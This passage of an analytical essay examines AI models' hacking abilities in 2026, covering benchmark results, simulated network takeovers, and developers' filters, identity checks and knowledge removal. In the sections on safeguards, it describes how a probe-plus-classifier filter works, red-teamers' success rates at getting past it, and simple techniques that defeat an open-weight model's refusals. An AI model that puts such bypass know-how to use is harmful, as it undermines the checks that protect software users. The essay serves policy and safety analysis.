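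Opus 5 is also half the price of Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights and extra filters. If an attempt uses about as much text with either model, and Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5, then an exploit from Opus 5 costs about two-thirds as much as one from Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 84% as much on Firefox 147, and about 1.6 times as much on OSS-Fuzz. The lack of security training in Opus 5 would be little protection against someone with unfiltered access to both models.

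The gap might matter more on hard problems. On ExploitGym, the larger set of known flaws, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Opus 5 was behind with six hours. Mythos 5 apparently made better use of the extra time, so an attacker who wants one difficult exploit and can wait for it would still prefer Mythos 5.

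### Eight weeks of general progress

Anthropic says it trained neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 on security tasks, so such training should not explain the difference between them. The models came out eight weeks apart and cost the same per word. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox 147, almost sixfold, and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench, about fiftyfold. Because the ExploitBench increase starts from only two successes, the true factor could be as low as 14 or in the hundreds.

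Scores on the other tests improved less. The CyScenarioBench score rose by a factor of 1.4, and the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success rose by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1, depending on which figure for Opus 4.8 is right. The number of complete OSS-Fuzz exploits rose from zero to four.

Leaving security tasks out of training therefore does not stop hacking ability from rising with general ability. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also trained without security tasks and released only 24 days before Opus 5, produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. Among models with the same stated policy, the number of full ExploitBench exploits ranges from 0 to 99, a much larger gap than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

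Opus 5 had also caught up with April's Mythos Preview on several measures. It completed slightly more steps on ExploitBench (10.1 against 9.9), found flaws in slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets, and gained partial control about as often on Firefox 147. But it produced full exploits less often, in 52.4% of the Firefox attempts against 70.8%, and completed 4 OSS-Fuzz exploits against 12. On this evidence, leaving security tasks out of training might delay a given level of hacking ability in public models by a few months.

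### Simulated networks

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and Anthropic published the results in the model's card. On the company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over, Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Mythos 5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had each succeeded in six. That difference could be chance, so AISI described the three models as comparable.

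AISI has tested models on a harder version of that network, with anti-virus software on every machine and older, weaker protocols switched off, and none has completed it. Opus 5 got the furthest, to step 22 of 23, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On a simulated industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview has completed, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

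Opus 5 was therefore about as good as the Mythos models at breaking into networks, although it was clearly worse at writing exploits. Much of this is probably because AISI fills its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, which an intruder who plans patiently can use without an original browser exploit. The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 worked in a similar way. Opus 5's weakness at finishing exploits seems to matter little against targets like these.

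AISI's networks have no defenders who respond, and the model starts with access to one machine. CyScenarioBench has a responsive defence, and Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on it. AISI also tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic released.

### What else differed

Opus 5's lack of security training can explain why it writes fewer exploits than Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 had such training. Anthropic has not said whether it did, including in the training and cybersecurity sections of the Mythos 5 card. Those sections describe a mixture of public, private and model-generated data, followed by training towards the values that Anthropic wants its models to have.

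The few other clues conflict. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. In July, Anthropic linked Opus 5's weaker exploits to its lack of security training. If neither Mythos model had any security training, that lack can't explain why Opus 5's exploits are weaker than theirs. If Mythos 5 did have some, Anthropic either changed its approach after April or used "explicitly" in a narrow sense.

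Later releases have not resolved this question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the security tests, including ExploitBench and Firefox 147. The card's training section describes the data in much the same general terms as the earlier cards and doesn't mention security tasks.

Size is another possible cause. Lee and Brumley observed that larger Anthropic models reached higher tiers on ExploitBench, with Mythos Preview first, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 about level, and the small Haiku 4.5 last. Opus 5's lower price suggests that it is smaller than Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

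The best argument that training matters more than size is that Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 at writing exploits but set new records on tests of programming and office work, and sometimes beat Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If exploit writing were only programming plus general reasoning, a model that matches Mythos 5 at both should have matched it at exploits too. Mowshowitz also attributed the gap partly to the training that Anthropic avoided.

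Anthropic found a similar pattern in biology, which weakens this argument. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, or slightly better, but the company had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model for work on novel weapons. A lack of security practice is unlikely to explain that difference. Mythos 5 may be better at long, difficult problems that standard tests measure badly, such as writing a browser exploit.

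The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to interpret, but the interpretation depends on what Anthropic counts as a cybersecurity task. Ordinary programming exercises can include tracking down a memory error in a C program, which is also the first step in many exploits. Some of the training data came from other models, and Anthropic hasn't said whether any of it came from Mythos Preview or covered security. A company can truthfully say that it did not deliberately teach hacking even if its training taught many of the skills hacking requires. But a developer that also removed those exercises to hold back hacking ability would be removing programming practice.

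Some of the improvement might also come from knowledge of specific flaws. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, and the V8 flaws in ExploitBench date back as far as 2024, so the data may have included write-ups of some of them. This is less of a problem for OSS-Fuzz, which uses fully patched programs. Opus 5 made only four complete exploits there, but nobody had pointed out the programs' flaws to it, and Opus 4.8 had made none.

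### Missing practice and missing text

Leaving security tasks out of training differs from deleting security text from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology text. Leaving out tasks happens at a later stage and withholds practice rather than information. In its published accounts of how it trained these models, Anthropic mentions general cleaning and filtering of the data but not removing discussions of exploits. Opus 5 was presumably trained on thousands of them, so its 99 exploits on ExploitBench are not evidence that filtering exploits out of the training data would fail.

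The results for these models show how much a model can achieve with only reading and general programming practice. Barez and colleagues, who doubted that unlearning could remove abilities built from harmless parts, would expect most of this ability to come from the programming practice. Someone who thinks the danger lies in specific exploits would expect the reading to matter more, and could point out that ExploitBench also gives the model a description of the flaw and the patch.

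The missing experiment is the reverse of Opus 5's training. A developer would delete exploit write-ups and other hacking text before pretraining, then let the model practise on flawed programs. Practice would probably teach the model much of what the deleted text contained, because software gives quick feedback. If so, deleting the text would help only if the developer also left out the practice, and each measure would look weaker when tested alone than when the two were combined. No developer has published results for a model trained with both measures.

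## Restricting uses and users instead of removing knowledge, June to December 2026

Opus 5 became good at hacking although Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, so the company needed another way to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic screened what people asked its models to do and, for riskier work, checked who was asking. OpenAI did much the same. On 9 June, Anthropic introduced its strictest screening with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 and therefore the same underlying skill at writing exploits.

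### Screening requests

The filter on Fable 5 and Opus 5 has two stages. The first is a *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's activations during every request and flags anything that resembles an attack. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges and kept adding attacks generated by its automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out alone, because attackers could use those on a large scale.

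A blocked user may still get an answer from an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. The news site CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 is impressive at security work, so users would still get substantial help, though nothing unique to Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 had finished almost no exploits on ExploitBench, so switching models takes away most of what Fable 5 would add for someone who wants an exploit.

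Any filter of this kind blocks harmless requests too, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. The probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the second model blocks 95% of the flagged harmful requests and 5% of the flagged harmless ones. The probe then sends 990 harmful and 19,980 harmless requests to the second model, which blocks about 940 of the harmful ones and 999 of the harmless ones. More than half of the blocked requests are harmless, although the filter blocks only one harmless request in a thousand.

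Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests the *safety margin*. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

### Activities instead of facts

In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
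|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malicious programs, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until there are better ways to confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
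| Benign | Repairing known flaws, analysing malicious programs, asking about past flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Nearly all the activities in the table draw on the same knowledge. A user can have the model explain how a famous flaw worked and repair it, but can't have it write the exploit. A programmer who understands the flaw well enough to repair it knows much of what the exploit writer needs. Unlearning would have to separate the knowledge used for repair from the knowledge used for exploits inside the model, while a filter only has to recognise a request for an exploit.

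A filter can also take account of the user. Anthropic wrote that a legitimate break-in differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. That information isn't in the model's weights, so no method of removing knowledge could use it.

The limit on which flaws a model may find moves as other models improve. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find, but saw no point in blocking searches that many public models could already do. It applied the same reasoning to *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, which it proposed to grade from 0 to 4 for severity. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could have found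 the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This policy applies the idea of regeneration cost. Anthropic withholds an ability only while attackers would struggle to get it elsewhere, so each good model from a competitor weakens the case for withholding it.

### Source code and compiled programs

Opus 5 has nearly the same filter as Fable 5. The main difference is that anyone may use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. The filter still blocks searching compiled binaries for flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic reasoned that people who have a program's source code are mostly its developers, while people who search a binary are more often attackers who couldn't get the source. It acknowledged that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

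The reasoning is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read the code as easily as developers can. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues looked for in April were in open-source programs, and criminals may be using Opus 5 to search such programs. The binary rule gives more protection to companies that keep their source private, as Microsoft does with Windows, where the NSA found the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. But it also stops a hospital from checking a commercial program it has bought, unless the hospital gets an exemption.

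By allowing source-code searches, Anthropic gave the public nearly all of its best model's measured ability to find flaws, since Opus 5 did almost as well as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz. The protection now comes mainly from restricting exploit development. A novice who learns of a new flaw from Opus 5 still has no exploit, while an expert can write one by hand or use another model. This filter should hinder beginners more than experts, who also gain some help finding flaws.

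Anthropic also tested how hard the filter is to get past. It gave an attacking model up to 400 calls to make Opus 5 do tasks such as building ransomware or exploiting known flaws, and reported a very low success rate. It also hired three outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work on other tasks. Another firm spent around 16 hours and completed none, and a third ran an automated attacker 150 times per task without success.

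These efforts are short compared with what a criminal group could put in, and Anthropic does not expect the filter to be perfect. Still, they suggest that getting past the filter takes real work, and an attacker has to do it on Anthropic's servers, where the company can notice and close the account.

### Blocked work

The best public figures on how much the filters interfere with a model's work come from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks. Anthropic ran each task five times. Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of requests, spread over 26% of attempts. Opus 5's filters flagged 5% of requests, spread over 4% of attempts. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged requests in both cases.

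Fable 5 solved 33.7% of the tasks, Opus 5 44.4% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. If the attempts in which the filters intervened went no better than Opus 4.8's average, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest, and the filters lowered its overall score by roughly five points. This estimate assumes the flagged tasks were no harder than the others.

These tasks were legitimate work, and few look like hacking. But FrontierBench also includes computational biology, and Fable 5 has filters for that too, so some of the 42% may be unrelated to security. The drop to 5% can't all come from allowing source-code searches, because Anthropic had also reduced false alarms on ordinary defensive programming.

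Anthropic admitted the problem when it launched Fable 5, writing that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Defenders complained too. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argued that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits. Bianco urged organisations to rely less on AI whose restrictions somebody else controls. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so blocking it is an error by the company's own standards. Such an error does more harm during an attack, because the team has no time to appeal.

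### Verified users

Security professionals can apply for exemptions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts the blocks for approved defenders who hunt for bug bounties or research flaws. Companies can also apply for permission to do *penetration testing*, attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. OpenAI's Daybreak scheme offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI still monitors how they use it.

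Li and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024, but it required two versions of a model, while Anthropic's scheme needs only one set of weights. Anthropic can loosen or tighten the filter without retraining anything, as it did between Fable 5 and Opus 5, and it can restore the model's full ability for only one customer.

Checking a user's identity doesn't reveal what they will do with an exploit, and thieves can steal an approved account. Identity checks also favour established firms, which can prove who they are more easily than a teenager hunting for bug bounties at home, which is how many good security researchers started out.

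### Flaws that stay secret

Anthropic still withheld some details of specific flaws. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so Carlini and colleagues kept nearly all the details private. They described one flaw, in software that lets several virtual computers share one machine, without naming the product. Instead of the details, they published a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a document containing them. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April.

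The delay in fixing flaws came largely from people. Anthropic's staff sorted the findings and sent the most serious to professional reviewers, who checked them before anyone told the software's maker. The reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of a sample of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues deliberately limited how many reports they sent, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain open-source programs, and thought they might eventually have to relax the human checks. Anthropic promised to publish details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

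*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post from 29 September, reports that the partners in Project Glasswing had meanwhile found more than 10,000 flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and owners install the fix.

The head start was short. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with freely downloadable weights. Fasano and colleagues judged that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits by itself. A maker who heard about a flaw on the day of the April announcement and used all 135 days would have finished on 20 August. Makers who heard later had less time, or none, before attackers could download such a model.

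Publishing a fix for a flaw also reveals the flaw to attackers. Exploiting this is far cheaper than it was in 2008, when Brumley and colleagues produced crashing inputs from Microsoft's patches. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI studied the *patch gap*, the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox before they reach users' computers, and the researchers had GLM-5.3 work out the flaws from those fixes and write exploits. It succeeded against six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords.

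At $1,000 an exploit, the novice in the hypothetical hospital example could afford three, though someone with no training might struggle to set up the experiment. So for open-source programs, keeping the write-up of a flaw private now protects people only until the fix appears. Developers can still shorten the time users are exposed by delivering fixes sooner, or by withholding the repaired source code until users have the fix.

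### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest result so far on attacking a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that was harder than any the institute had used before. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak route left in on purpose, and it followed many standard defensive practices. The security company SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

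GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50.

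With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is very probably above 78%. If $168 is a typical price for a run, an attacker in the same position would expect to pay little more than $200 for a successful break-in. Luck and repeated attempts hardly matter at this rate, though they mattered a great deal when an agent succeeded once in a hundred runs.

The test conditions favoured the models, however. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started inside the network. Next time, AISI plans to test starting outside the network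 and starting inside it separately.

The security company Irregular found clearer limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. Evidently, GPT-6 Astra can take over a fairly small hardened network every time but can't break into everything.

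OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, write working zero-day exploits for many hardened real systems, or can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI thought its own result supported it, particularly the second condition.

Zero Energy also tests how much withholding target details protects a network. Its designers had invented the company, and the models had no internet access, so they could not have learned the layout from a search engine or from training. They learned what they needed by exploring. AISI also saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. Keeping a network's layout secret therefore probably gives little protection against a capable model that is already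 inside.

Secrecy should still help in some situations. Exploring an unfamiliar network takes many actions, any of which may give the intruder away. An intruder who already has a map can skip most of them. Nobody was watching for intruders at Zero Energy. A detail that lets an attacker in from outside, such as a working password, also keeps its value, because AISI's mistake spared the models much of the work of getting in. And some details about the target, such as the strain that the centrifuges at Natanz could take, may not be on the network at all.

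### Models that anyone can download

Filters and identity checks work because the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filter. AISI's test with the safeguards off therefore gives a fair idea of what an equally capable open-weight model would do for anyone.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, estimates that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model best at hacking, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag continues, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive around the middle of 2027.

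The estimate is hard to reconcile fully with Anthropic's. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release is January or February, earlier than Mythos Preview, yet Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The disagreement may be small, since Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and a model can be good at building exploits while scoring less well on other things. Anthropic also sells a competing product, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger of a free one.

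In its July measurements, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but it warned that this did not show whether they would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A month later, GLM-5.3 made a good part of that jump.

These models have some safeguards, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests and the refusals come with the weights, but the safeguards are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the refusals of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

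Restricting access to the best models gives defenders about six or seven months, and the value of that time depends on how many flaws makers can repair and how many machines owners can update. Some commentators therefore overstated the case when they concluded that restrictions were pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments and companies could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

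Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* at the end of October, after a rush of announcements of serious flaws that some people called Black October. Lambert thought the strain on security teams was largely a sign that the system was working, as more people and money went into repairs. Such a rush is poor evidence about attacks, because defenders searching harder would also produce one.

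The remaining option is to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filter biology data because nobody can recall published weights, and that reason applies equally to hacking. Knowledge that a model never acquired is missing from every copy, and it stays missing when somebody disables the refusals. An attacker has to put it back, which takes some effort even if the removal was incomplete. On this view, a developer who insists on publishing weights should remove what it can, because an imperfect safeguard that is present in every copy is better than a good one that works only on the developer's server.

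The Firefox experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on knowledge removal to prevent AI-assisted hacking. GLM-5.3 got the specifics it needed from Mozilla's published fixes and used its general ability to read and write code for the rest. Deleting exploit write-ups from its training data might have made it worse at writing exploits, but it could still have read the fixes.

Removing knowledge from a model also harms defenders, and developers can't make exceptions for them. Anthropic can lift a filter for a verified security team, but everyone who downloads a model gets the same one. Security teams that follow Bianco's advice and run their own models would be among the first to notice the missing knowledge.

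Removing knowledge from training data also depends on the developers who are least likely to do it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with refusals that simple tricks defeat, although better refusals would have reduced the model's programming ability only slightly. Such a developer has little reason to delete text that makes its model better at code, and one company's deletions do not affect the weights that another has already released.

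Like removing knowledge, leaving out practice at attacks gives a protection that stays with the weights, because an ability the model never developed is missing from every copy. Anthropic says it left out such practice with Opus 5. The missing ability may be harder to restore than a set of facts. Extra hacking practice barely helped gpt-oss in 2025, apparently because the model couldn't yet finish long tasks. But developers have been improving models' ability to finish long tasks for ordinary programming, and Opus 5 became good at writing exploits without practice at attacks.
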